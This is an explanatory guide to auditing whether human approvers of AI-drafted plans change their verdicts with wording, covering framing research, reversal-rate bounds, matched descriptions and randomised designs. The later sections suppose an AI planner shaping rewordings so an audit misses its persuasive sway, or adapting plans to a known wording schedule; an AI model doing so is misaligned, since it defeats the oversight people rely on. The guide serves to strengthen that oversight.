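# How to test whether human approval of AI plans depends on their wording

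## What an audit of wording sensitivity measures

A wording audit is an experiment on the people who approve or reject plans that AI systems draft. The auditor describes one plan in two ways, keeping the actions and facts the same, and checks whether the verdict changes. If it does, approval depends partly on how the AI system writes.

Whether approval depends on wording matters because many organisations, and some laws, rely on human approval as a safeguard. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but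 nobody has settled how to check this. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments. An auditor using a checklist confirms that the overseer has been trained and that a stop button exists, while an experiment measures what overseers do. Checklists are cheaper but can certify oversight that doesn't work, and experimental results may not carry over from one workplace to another. A wording audit is an experiment that tests only whether approval depends on how a plan is worded.

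Plans are a natural place to run an audit of wording sensitivity. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, often stop to ask a person for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Someone who relies on the plan this way has little besides its text to judge by.

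Suppose an AI system looks after a company's customer database and submits this plan to an operations manager:

> Wording A: Move 10,000 customer records to the new database tonight. 9,800 records will keep their notes. The move is irreversible.

> Wording B: Move 10,000 customer records to the new database tonight. 200 records will lose their notes. The move is irreversible.

The manager is the decider, the person who approves or rejects the plan. Each text is a wording, or frame. Both texts commit the AI system to the same move, and a reader can get the same facts from either by simple subtraction. Description invariance is the requirement that the manager give the same verdict on both. A framing effect is a change in the verdict caused by the change in description alone, which violates that requirement.

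### The disease problem

In the standard demonstration of a framing effect, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the sure programme.

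A second group, of 155 people, read the same story with the programmes described by deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die. Under the gamble, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure programme. Saving 200 of the 600 people at risk means that 400 die, and the two versions of the gamble are also equivalent, so the change in wording alone lowered support for the sure programme by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

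Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Talk of lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths. Saving 200 then seems worth more than a third of saving 600, which favours the sure programme. Talk of deaths sets the reference point at no deaths. Losing 400 people then seems more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble. (The theory also has people distort the stated probabilities, and here that pushes in the same direction.)

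Tversky and Kahneman later stated the principle that these answers violate, called invariance, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). It holds that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. They count two texts as the same problem if the decider, on reflection, would see them as alternative descriptions of one thing. The decider should then make the same choice from either text, even without reflecting. They considered invariance the least disputed assumption behind the standard theory of rational choice. Theorists had dropped other assumptions to fit what people do, but all had kept this one.

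The 1986 paper also describes a medical experiment by McNeil and colleagues that more closely resembles the approval of plans. Respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after reading the same statistics as either survival rates or mortality rates. For surgery, they read either that 90 of 100 patients live through the post-operative period or that 10 die during it. For radiation, they read either that all 100 live through the treatment or that none die. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those who read the survival figures and 44% of those who read the mortality figures. The gap was no smaller for experienced physicians than for clinic patients, which counts against the idea that professionals are immune to the effect of wording. However, the 26-point gap is about half the size of the gap in the disease problem.

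The disease problem has held up fairly well. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists four replications of work from the 1981 article, all successful. In one of them, Otterbring and colleagues (2021) repeated the disease problem and found the effect with real diseases and a hypothetical one. David Mandel has argued that the effect is a linguistic artifact. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the two texts not equivalent. Joe and Leif reran the problem to test Mandel's claim and reported in *Exactly*, a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, that the effect persists with more precise wording.

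None of this shows how large the effect is for the operations manager. In the disease problem, people choose between two programmes, one of them a gamble, whereas an approver accepts or rejects a single plan. Tversky and Kahneman also called their effects large and systematic but "by no means universal". The auditor therefore has to measure whether a particular group of decision-makers shows the effect on the plans it handles.

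### What a reversal shows

Suppose the manager would approve the move in wording A and reject it in wording B. The plan is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends partly on the wording. One of the two verdicts is a mistake, unless the plan is so evenly balanced that either answer would do.

The auditor can reach that conclusion without knowing whether the move is a good idea. Tversky and Kahneman compared the situation to a walk in the mountains: if the taller of two peaks seems to change with the vantage point, some of the walker's impressions must be wrong, even if the walker can't look up the heights. This is useful for an audit because nobody knows the right verdict in advance for many plans, and Langer and colleagues name the lack of a clear ground truth as one of the difficulties in testing oversight. But the auditor can't tell from a reversal which verdict to discard. Tversky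 and Kahneman likewise wrote that it is not obvious which preference should be given up in the disease problem.

A reversal need not be irrational, either. Rewording every plan in one's head is work, and Tversky and Kahneman allowed that acting on the most readily available frame can sometimes be a reasonable way to save effort. That reasoning applies to a manager with forty plans to review. But even a reasonable reversal still weakens the safeguard, because it gives whoever writes the description some control over the verdict, and here the writer is the AI system whose plan is under review.

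The auditor also can't determine whether wording affects people's approval by asking them. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people are normally unaware of alternative frames and of how those frames would affect their preferences, and they would want their preferences to be independent of the frame. So a manager may sincerely but wrongly report that wording makes no difference to her. People also sometimes change their minds about an identical text, so one reversal after a wording change doesn't prove that the wording caused it. Some audits include same-wording repeats for this reason.

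### The average wording effect and the reversal rate

Each plan has two verdicts to compare, the one the decider would give on wording A and the one the same decider would give on wording B. An auditor can summarise these pairs in two ways.

The average wording effect is the approval rate under wording A minus the approval rate under wording B, in percentage points. The reversal rate is the share of plans on which the two verdicts differ. Plans that the decider would approve in both wordings add equally to both approval rates and cancel in the subtraction, which leaves:

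- average wording effect = share approved only under A − share approved only under B
- reversal rate = share approved only under A + share approved only under B

The reversal rate is therefore never smaller than the size of the average effect. It can be much larger. Take 100 plans on which a decider's verdicts would fall out like this:

| | Approve under B | Reject under B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
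| Approve under A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Reject under A | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The approval rate is 60% in either wording, so the average wording effect is zero. Yet the verdict on 20 of the 100 plans depends on which wording the decider reads. An AI system would get 60 approvals by always using wording A or always using wording B, 70 by choosing the better wording for each plan, and 50 by choosing the worse one. The reversal rate equals the 20-point difference between the best and worst results, so it also measures how much a drafter could gain by using the better wording for each plan instead of the worse one.

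Statisticians know this problem from medicine and product testing. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, imagine a drug that raises survival among 1,000 patients by 25 percentage points. It might save 250 people and kill nobody, or save 350 and kill 100. The average effect is the same, but the drug changes the outcome for 25% of patients in the first case and 45% in the second. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a starker example from website experiments. If the click rate is 50% on both the old page and the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have reversed every user's decision about whether to click.

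Kallus also proves that an experiment in which each person sees only one version cannot in general pin down how many people the change harmed, however many people take part. Exceptions arise when one version produces no variation at all, as it would if a decider approved everything in wording A. The two approval rates do set limits, though. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, set out the bounds for the share of people whom a treatment turns from a good outcome to a bad one. Carried over to wordings, the share of plans approved only under A is

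- at least the approval rate under A minus the approval rate under B, or zero if that difference is negative;
- at most the approval rate under A or the rejection rate under B, whichever is smaller.

If we count choosing the sure programme as approval in the disease problem, the lower bound is 72 − 22 = 50% and the upper bound is 72%. So if the two groups were alike, and ignoring sampling error, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure programme under one description and the gamble under the other. We can infer this without asking any student twice. The bounds are much less informative for the 100 plans in the table, because two approval rates of 60% are compatible with any reversal rate from 0 to 80%.

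Liang and Wu show that computing the bounds on the reversal rate separately within subgroups of plans never widens them and often tightens them. Suppose that 50 of the 100 plans delete data and 50 only add data. The deletions have an approval rate of 60% under wording A and 40% under wording B, and the additions have 60% under A and 80% under B. The overall rate is 60% under both wordings, so the totals alone can't rule out a reversal rate of zero. But at least 10 deletion plans must be approved only under A, and at least 10 addition plans only under B, so the reversal rate is at least 20%.

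The average effect is also meaningful only if "A" stands for the same kind of wording on every plan, such as the wording that counts what the company keeps. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) considers sales pitches generated by an algorithm, where one customer's two possible pitches may differ in how concrete they are and another's in how emotional they are. If nothing orders the two texts systematically, the average effect is zero by construction, whatever the pitches do to individual customers. The same would happen if an auditor had a language model write two paraphrases of each plan and labeled them A and B by coin toss. Swapping the labels on a plan does not, however, change the reversal rate.

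### What stability does not show

A decider who approves every plan has an average wording effect of zero and a reversal rate of zero. So does one who rejects every plan, or one who decides by the time of day a plan arrives, provided both wordings would arrive at the same time. All three satisfy description invariance without evaluating the plans.

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. If people approve 97% of plans in both wordings, the reversal rate cannot exceed 6%, even if every rejection depends on the wording. A low rate would then be very weak evidence of how carefully people read.

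An auditor who finds stable verdicts should therefore also report the approval rates and look for separate evidence that the deciders reject bad plans. Langer and colleagues propose studies of this kind, which would test whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs. A decider can pass such a test and still be swayed by wording, or fail it despite giving stable verdicts.

### Three choices for the auditor

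The auditor must decide whether each decider sees a given plan in one wording (a between-subject design) or in both (a within-subject design). A within-subject design shows reversals directly, but the order of presentation can affect the answers, as Gelman and colleagues note of within-person experiments in general. The auditor can run the test openly or hide the test plans among real ones as covert audit items, so that the deciders treat them as ordinary work. The auditor must also decide how many decisions to collect, because with only a few, a steady decider can look erratic or a real wording effect can go undetected.

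## Writing two descriptions of the same plan

A difference in approval counts as a wording effect only if both texts describe the same plan. The easiest way to ensure this is to write both from one list of facts. The auditor lists what the AI system will do, what that will cost, what could go wrong and how likely each outcome is, then writes two texts from the list that differ in one feature of the language. People who haven't seen the list write down the facts they find in each text. The pair passes if their facts for each text match the original list.

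Suppose an AI system proposes to update the software behind a company's online checkout. The auditor's list has four entries:

- Action: install the update on all 40 servers at 2 a.m. on Sunday.
- Cost: the shop closes for 10 minutes.
- Probability: the update has a 95% chance of working and a 5% chance of failing.
- Risk: after a failure, the AI system restores the old software, and the shop loses every order placed since the update.

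From this list the auditor writes a pair, and a colleague suggests a shorter alternative to wording A:

> Wording A: Install the checkout update on all 40 servers at 2 a.m. on Sunday. The shop will close for 10 minutes. The update has a 95% chance of working. If it fails, the AI system will restore the old software, and the shop will lose every order placed since the update.

> Wording B: Install the checkout update on all 40 servers at 2 a.m. on Sunday. The shop will close for 10 minutes. The update has a 5% chance of failing. If it fails, the AI system will restore the old software, and the shop will lose every order placed since the update.

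> Wording C: Install the checkout update on all 40 servers at 2 a.m. on Sunday. The shop will close for 10 minutes. The update has a 95% chance of working. If the update fails, the AI system will restore the old software.

Wordings A and B pass because a reader can recover all four entries from either. Wording C fails because a reader can't tell from it that the shop may lose orders. If managers approved C more often than B, the auditor couldn't tell whether they preferred the wording or didn't know about the risk. To find the omission, the auditor has to look for each list entry in the text. Checking C's sentences against the list wouldn't reveal it, because they are all true.

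Wordings A and B also differ in a single sentence. If the auditor had moved the mention of the lost orders to the top of B as well, either change could have caused a gap in approval.

### Which changes keep the facts the same

The checkout pair uses attribute wording, which describes one property of a thing in either positive or negative terms, such as a survival rate or a mortality rate. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that people usually rate the thing more highly when the description is positive. Attribute wording suits plan approval because it needs only one plan and most plans have a success rate, an error rate or a share of items affected.

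Gain and loss wording presents the same result as either a gain or a loss, as in the disease problem. A tester could describe a security plan as protecting 200 of 600 exposed accounts or as leaving 400 of the 600 exposed. Both descriptions have to give the total, because a reader who learns only that the plan protects 200 accounts can't work out how many remain exposed.

Reordering the sentences keeps the facts the same unless the sentences describe steps whose order matters. Adding emphasis is riskier because emphatic words tend to add new claims. "Only a 5% chance of failing" adds the judgement that 5% is low. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a large set of reworded dilemmas to test language models. One of their techniques makes an option more vivid, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", which adds the claim that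 censoring will work.

Changing the stated author of a plan, such as from "drafted by an AI system" to "drafted by the senior engineer", changes the facts in the description. A manager may have good reason to trust one author more. An auditor can test such labels, but the result measures trust in the author. Calling the same AI system a "tool" or an "employee", as in an experiment described in the next section, is a borderline case because "employee" may suggest that somebody is responsible for its work.

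### What a choice of words can reveal

A manager may learn different things even from wordings A and B. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that a reader can learn something from the writer's choice between two true descriptions. Two texts are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. They are information equivalent if a reader can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the writer's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie hold that a framing effect shows irrationality only if the texts are information equivalent.

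Their standard example is a cup filled halfway. Speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before. In an experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount. When the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup", they tended to choose the one that had been full. A description can also reveal what speakers think of what they're describing. Participants reporting on a research team were more likely to count its successes if the team was strong, and its failures if it was weak.

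By the same reasoning, a manager who reads "95% chance of working" may infer that most updates are less likely to work, or that the writer recommends this one, though neither point is on the auditor's list.

*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. Some of the 414 students read that a basketball player "made 40%" of his shots, and others read that he "missed 60%". The first group rated his value to the team at 4.93 on a ten-point scale, and the second group rated it at 3.42. Other students read the same descriptions and guessed what percentage of his shots a typical player makes. Those who read "made" guessed 42%, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%. A further group was given one of these guesses and a full description of the player ("made 40% of his shots and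 missed 60%"). They rated him 5.50 if the guess came from a reader of "made" and 4.46 if it came from a reader of "missed". So the inference about what is typical was enough to produce a gap, though a smaller one.

If inferences about the typical player cause the gap, people who already know what is typical should show less of it. In a second experiment, with 364 people recruited online, the gap between "made" and "missed" was 2.27 points for those who knew nothing about professional basketball and 0.56 for those who knew most. For a medical treatment, where knowing basketball was no help, the same people showed a gap of about 2.4 points whatever their basketball score. (An unplanned analysis complicates this result. The gap shrank with knowledge among women, while men showed no gap at any level.)

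An auditor can therefore state the usual figure in both texts. Both checkout descriptions could include the sentence "Of the company's last 100 updates, 90 worked and 10 failed." Managers then don't have to guess whether 95% is good. They may still take the favourable wording as a recommendation, so the sentence should reduce the leak but not eliminate it.

In oversight, the objection also depends on who writes the description. McKenzie and colleagues argue that readers can reasonably respond to wording because speakers choose their words in predictable ways. A manager who treats cheerful wording as a good sign is therefore right only if the AI system writes more cheerfully about its better plans. If it describes every plan by its chance of success, that choice of wording carries no information about the plan, and the manager is mistaken. An auditor with access to old plans can check this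 by comparing how the system described them with how they turned out.

### The "at least" reading

The objection to the disease problem applies to any plan that contains numbers, because readers may take a figure as a minimum. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) asked people who had just answered a version of the problem, set in a war zone, how they understood the number in the sure option. Sixty-four percent chose "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who chose "at least". Saving at least 200 of 600 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so anyone who reads the numbers this way has a good reason to answer the two versions differently.

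When Mandel stated both outcomes of the sure option ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the share choosing "at least" fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

The customer-records example in the previous section has the same weakness. A manager could read "9,800 records will keep their notes" as "at least 9,800" and "200 records will lose their notes" as "at least 200", and the second reading describes a worse plan.

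One remedy is to write "exactly", but that may not be enough. In Mandel's experiment the word narrowed the gap, though not by a statistically significant amount, and in the larger replication by Joe and Leif the effect persisted. Their colleague Uri uses the problem in his classes with "exactly" included. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 lives, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

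Stating both halves of each option works better, but DeKay (2026) found in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that this doesn't remove the effect entirely. He gave each of 1,697 American adults four choices between a sure option and a gamble, modelled on the disease problem. With the standard descriptions, 23.8% chose the gamble in the gain wording and 47.5% in the loss wording. With both halves of both options stated, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so the gap fell from about 24 points to 10. DeKay suggests that earlier studies may have missed this remaining gap because they were small.

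He also varied which half of each option people read, and this mattered more than the switch between gains and losses:

| What the text states | Share choosing the gamble, gain wording | Share choosing the gamble, loss wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good half of the sure option, bad half of the gamble | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Both halves of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Bad half of the sure option, good half of the gamble | 62.0% | 82.3% |

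The gain and loss texts in each row state the same halves, and the share choosing the gamble differs between them by 9 to 20 points. That share moves by 51 or 62 points within each column, where only the choice of halves changes. The standard disease problem changes both the gain or loss wording and the choice of halves, because the gain text states the good half of the sure option and the loss text states the bad half.

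The auditor can write a stricter pair of descriptions for the checkout update. Wording A would give the update "a 95% chance of working and a 5% chance of not working", and wording B "a 5% chance of failing and a 95% chance of not failing". Both would include the sentence about the last 100 updates.

The stricter pair tests whether wording matters when both descriptions state everything. If the AI system normally states only the chance of success, managers never see such descriptions in their work, so a small gap in approval between them is weak evidence about the descriptions they do see. The original pair tests whether the AI system could sway a manager by choosing which true half to state. That is closer to the reason for running an audit, so an auditor who can test only one pair should usually keep the original and report that managers may draw inferences from what each description leaves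 out.

### Telling deciders that chance picked the wording

McKenzie and colleagues accept that a wording assigned at random gives no information about the plan. But a manager who doesn't know the wording was assigned at random will still read the text as though someone had chosen its words. The students in the basketball experiment did so, even though their texts were assigned at random.

The auditor can therefore add a notice saying, "A program picked this description at random from two that state the same facts." If managers believe the notice and still approve more plans in wording A, the gap can't be explained by what they read into a writer's choice of wording.

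The notice should state that the description was chosen at random, as well as that the facts in both descriptions match. McKenzie and colleagues report an experiment in which 45% of people rated ground beef differently when it was labelled "85% lean" than when it was labelled "15% fat". The experimenters then put the labels side by side and explained that only the description differed, but just 15% changed a rating. The experimenters had not told people that the label was chosen by chance, so they could still reasonably think that a seller who mentions fat is selling fatty beef.

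The notice reveals that the plan is part of a test, so it can't be used on covert audit items. It also encourages managers to work out the other description by subtraction, so the audit measures how they decide when warned. A compromise is to show the notice to a random half of the managers and compare the wording effect in the two halves. If the effect is much smaller with the notice, the managers without it may have been drawing inferences from the wording, or the notice may have made the others read more carefully. If the effect is about the same in both halves, inferences about the writer's motives probably contribute little to it.

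Neither a notice nor better drafting can answer one objection. McKenzie and colleagues argue that calling a reversal a mistake assumes that one verdict is best for the decider. A manager may never have decided how many lost orders she would accept in exchange for a faster checkout. Approving and rejecting the plan could then both be reasonable, even if she would be just as undecided about a slightly better plan. This weakens the previous section's claim that one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong unless the plan is evenly balanced, but not the audit's finding about the safeguard, because the manager's verdict still depended on the wording.

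### Checking a pair before use

The auditor who wrote the texts knows what they are supposed to say and will tend to read that into them, so raters who don't know the hypothesis are more likely to notice a missing risk. Each rater should read only one text of a pair and list the actions, costs, risks and probabilities in it, because someone who has read both can fill a gap in one from memory of the other. A separate group can then compare the two texts side by side and point out any unintended differences.

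The single-text raters can also help detect leaks. The auditor can ask them how often such updates usually work, whether the writer seems to favour the plan, and whether they take "95%" to mean exactly, at least or at most that figure. Leong and colleagues asked their participants similar questions, as did Mandel. If readers of A and readers of B give different answers, the two descriptions are logically equivalent at best. The raters and deciders should have similar knowledge of the subject, because experts have less need to infer what is typical.

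A two-way entailment check tests whether someone who accepts everything in one text must also accept everything in the other, and then tests the reverse. Wording A of the checkout plan entails wording C, but C doesn't entail A, because C doesn't mention the lost orders. A check only from A to C would have passed C. Even a two-way check can't detect the "at least" reading or a hint about the writer's opinion, so it only supplements the human raters.

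Language models can run such checks on more pairs than people could read. Hwang and colleagues had a model score each of their rewordings on whether it preserved the facts, showed the intended feature, changed nothing else and read naturally. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.81. But one of their examples, presented as preserving the facts, changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". This drops the claim that the post is harmful, which is surely relevant to whether someone should remove it. So people should read at least a sample of the rewordings the model passes.

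The same study shows why an audit may need a plain paraphrase as a third text. It tested three small language models. Rewordings that stressed particular values changed 36% to 47% of their decisions on average, against 18% to 21% for paraphrases with no intended slant. Making an option more vivid changed 9% to 17%, about as many as paraphrasing the same options did (11% to 19%). The comparison is also useful when people make the decisions. If a neutral paraphrase reverses as many verdicts as wording B does, the auditor has no evidence that the feature under test matters.

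As a final check, an auditor can show deciders both texts after they have given their verdicts and ask whether the two deserve the same treatment. If many deciders name a relevant difference, the texts may not be equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman left it to the decider to say whether two texts describe the same problem but, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, reported no figures on what people say. Frisch (1993), whom McKenzie and colleagues cite, asked people who had just reversed their choice in the disease problem whether the two versions deserved the same treatment. Only 69% said yes in one experiment, and 47% in another.

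### Mirrored versions

Even a well-matched pair of descriptions can mislead if the auditor uses each wording for a different plan. Suppose 80% of managers approve the checkout update when they read about its chance of success, and 70% when they read about its chance of failure. For the customer-records move, 60% approve with the favourable wording and 50% with the unfavourable one. An auditor who shows only the favourable description of the update and the unfavourable description of the move will find a gap of 30 points. Only 10 of those points come from the wording, and the other 20 arise because managers prefer the update.

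The auditor can solve this problem by preparing two mirrored sets. One describes the update favourably and the move unfavourably, and the other does the reverse. Each plan then appears in both wordings, so comparing its approval under the two gives the true effect of 10 points.

When a plan compares two things, swapping their names can also produce a second description of the same plan. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a news report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. In one version girls did "just as well as" boys, in the other boys did just as well as girls, and the rest of the text was identical. Participants then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Among those who didn't say the comparison had influenced them, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, and 35% did after reading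 the reverse. Among those who said it had, the figures were 51% and 29%.

The mirrored version shows that the order of the two names accounts for much of the 77%, apparently because readers take the group named second as the standard. With only one version, a researcher might have attributed the figure to an existing stereotype. An AI system that writes "the new supplier is as reliable as the current one" likewise makes the current supplier the standard, and an auditor can test the effect by swapping the two suppliers in the sentence.

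Mirroring also guards against a preference for whichever option comes first. Hwang and colleagues made a second copy of each dilemma with the two options' labels swapped. An auditor whose form has "approve" and "reject" buttons can similarly swap their positions.

### Why the AI planner should not write the rewordings unchecked

The result of the audit depends on how the two descriptions differ. If the AI system that drafted the plan also wrote the second description, the system under audit would control that difference, even though using it is convenient because it already has the details. If it made both descriptions equally persuasive, managers would approve the plan at about the same rate with either one, and the audit would miss how much the system's usual style sways them.

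A rewording can also drift from the original without any such strategy. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model classified each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. Nearly 6% of the summaries also gave noticeably more weight to the opening of the source. In a plan, this could mean that a risk near the end gets less attention. The models were small or old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and some of the disagreements may be errors by the classifier, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The results still show that sentiment and emphasis are worth checking when a plan is reworded.

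Even when two texts are both accurate, one can persuade people more than the other. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, asked 529 people to choose coffees or hotels after reading explanations written by a language model. Human raters and other models had checked the explanations. Disclosing how sustainable each product was barely changed people's choices. When the model framed the same information to encourage greener choices, 69% of selections were sustainable, and when it appealed to what other people choose, 67% were. The appeal to other people's choices adds a fact, so it would fail the list check in a wording audit.

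The audit should include the planner's original text, because that is what managers normally read. The auditor can use it as one wording and have a person, or a different model working only from the list of facts, write the other. Both texts should then go through the same checks. If the original leaves out a risk, the auditor should record that as a separate finding and add the risk before comparing approval rates.

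## Showing each plan in one randomly chosen wording

Once the auditor has two checked descriptions of a plan, the simplest experiment is to show each decider one of them, chosen at random. The plans or people that get wording A then differ from those that get wording B only by chance, so an approval gap too large to be due to chance must come from the wording. Nobody judges the same plan twice, so nobody feels pressure to repeat an earlier verdict.

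The design has two forms. In one, several people judge the same plan. For example, 40 managers at a company might each be able to approve the checkout update. The auditor tells 20 of them, picked at random, that the update has a 95% chance of working, and tells the other 20 that it has a 5% chance of failing. The difference in approval between the two groups shows how the wording affects managers like these when they judge that plan. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem used this form.

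In the other form, one decider judges many plans, each in a randomly chosen wording. A company can use this form when it has only one operations manager and so can't compare two groups of managers. If she receives 200 plans over three months, she reads about 100 in wording A, which always gives the chance of success, and about 100 in wording B. The result is only weak evidence of how her replacement would respond to the two wordings.

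An organisation with several managers and many plans must choose between randomly picking one wording for each manager and picking a new one for each plan. If the auditor picks once per manager, she reads every plan in the same style, as she would if the AI system always wrote that way. If the auditor picks again for each plan, she reads a mixture, and a text about failures may stand out among texts about successes. But the auditor can then compare the same manager's decisions under different wordings, so differences in strictness between managers don't blur the result. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, described the same trade-off for experiments in general. Giving one person several treatments is statistically efficient but lets one treatment affect the response to the next. Context still influences people who receive only one treatment, because that treatment becomes the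 context.

The choice also affects how much evidence the auditor has. Ten managers who each judge 20 plans produce 200 verdicts. If the auditor draws one wording for each manager, those verdicts depend on only ten random draws, so one lenient manager can shift the result for a whole wording.

### From eligible plan to recorded verdict

The auditor decides which plans are eligible before randomly choosing a wording for any of them. A plan is eligible if the AI system has finished it, both descriptions have passed their checks, and it can wait while someone writes the second description. An urgent security fix, for example, could not wait. Both descriptions must exist before the random choice, because a writer who knew that the manager would see wording B might take more care over it. The auditor also decides in advance what counts as approval, since managers often approve with changes or ask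 a question first.

The next step is blocking, which means sorting plans into blocks by risk and type, then drawing wordings at random separately within each block. Without blocking, most of the dangerous plans can get the same wording by chance. If 6 of 20 plans delete data, an even random split puts at least five of the six under the same wording about one time in seven. Plans in a live queue arrive one at a time, so the auditor prepares a list of draws for each block in advance. One simple way is to fill each list in sets of four, with two As and two Bs in random order in each set.

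Whoever decides whether a plan is eligible must not know which wording comes next. Otherwise, a colleague who wants the AI system to do well could hold back a doubtful plan until a favourable wording is due. This is easy with sets of four, because someone who has seen A, A and B knows that the next draw is B. The auditor can mix sets of four and six at random and have a program reveal each draw only after the plan is registered. The AI system shouldn't see the list either, since it could adapt the plan to the wording.

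For each plan, the auditor then logs:

- the block, the wording drawn and the time;
- the exact text on the decider's screen, including the title and any summary;
- any other material the decider opened, such as the AI system's original draft;
- the verdict, with any conditions attached to it.

The auditor needs to save the text as it appeared on the approval screen, as well as the file meant to be shown, because the screen may cut off long texts. If it drops the last sentence of the checkout plan, the manager never learns that the shop could lose orders.

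The auditor counts each plan under the wording it was randomly assigned, whatever happened afterwards. Medical researchers call this rule intention to treat. Suppose the text about failures often prompts the manager to phone an engineer, who also tells her the chance of success. The auditor keeps those plans in the B group even though the manager ended up with both descriptions. They are probably the plans that worried her most, and dropping them would leave the B group with easier plans than the A group. The auditor counts plans she never decides on as not approved, and can repeat the calculation with them counted as approved to see whether the answer changes.

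### The difference in approval rates

Suppose the manager judges 100 plans in each wording, half of them low-risk and half high-risk, with these results:

| | Approved in wording A | Approved in wording B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk plans | 45 of 50 (90%) | 42 of 50 (84%) | 6 points |
| High-risk plans | 21 of 50 (42%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 18 points |
| All plans | 66 of 100 (66%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 12 points |

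The estimated average wording effect is 66 − 54 = 12 percentage points. To see how far luck could have moved it, the auditor computes a 95% confidence interval. If pA and pB are the two approval rates and nA and nB the numbers of plans, the usual approximation is

pA − pB ± 1.96 × √[pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB]

The square root here is about 0.069, so the interval runs from −1.5 to 25.5 points. Reading about success may raise the manager's approval rate by about 25 points, or the wording may make no difference. With 400 plans in each wording, the same approval rates would give an interval from about 5 to 19 points. A later section covers how many decisions an audit needs.

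That calculation ignores the blocks. The auditor can instead find the difference within each block and average the two differences, which again gives 12 points. The interval narrows to between 0.8 and 23.2 points, because the large gap in approval between low-risk and high-risk plans no longer counts as noise. Only the blocked interval excludes zero, so an auditor who chose the method after seeing the results could pick the one that gave the preferred conclusion. The auditor therefore has to choose the method before the manager gives her first verdict. Both intervals also assume that the manager's verdict on one plan doesn't affect her verdict on the next.

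### What two approval rates leave open

The manager read each plan in only one wording, so nobody knows what she would have decided had she read the other. Even if the 66% and 54% were exact, we couldn't tell from them how many of her verdicts depend on the wording.

The possible answers follow from simple counting. Out of every 100 plans, let x be the number that she would approve in either wording. She would then approve 66 − x plans only in wording A and 54 − x only in wording B. The remaining plans, which she would reject in both, number 100 − x − (66 − x) − (54 − x) = x − 20. No group can have fewer than zero plans, so x must lie between 20 and 54. In terms of x, the reversal rate is

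(66 − x) + (54 − x) = 120 − 2x

This gives 12% when x is 54 and 80% when x is 20. The two extremes look like this:

| | Approve in both | Approve only in A | Approve only in B | Reject in both | Reversal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest reversals | 54 | 12 | 0 | 34 | 12% |
| Most reversals | 20 | 46 | 34 | 0 | 80% |

Two kinds of manager would each approve 66% of plans in wording A and 54% in wording B. The first would make the same decision in both wordings on 88 plans out of 100, and would approve the other 12 only in wording A. The second would make the same decision in both wordings on only 20 plans, and would approve every plan in at least one of the two wordings.

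For any pair of approval rates, the lower limit is the difference between them, and the upper limit is their sum or 200% minus their sum, whichever is smaller. A larger audit would measure the 66% and 54% approval rates more precisely but wouldn't bring these limits closer together, in line with Kallus's proof. When several managers judge one plan, the same algebra works with managers in place of plans.

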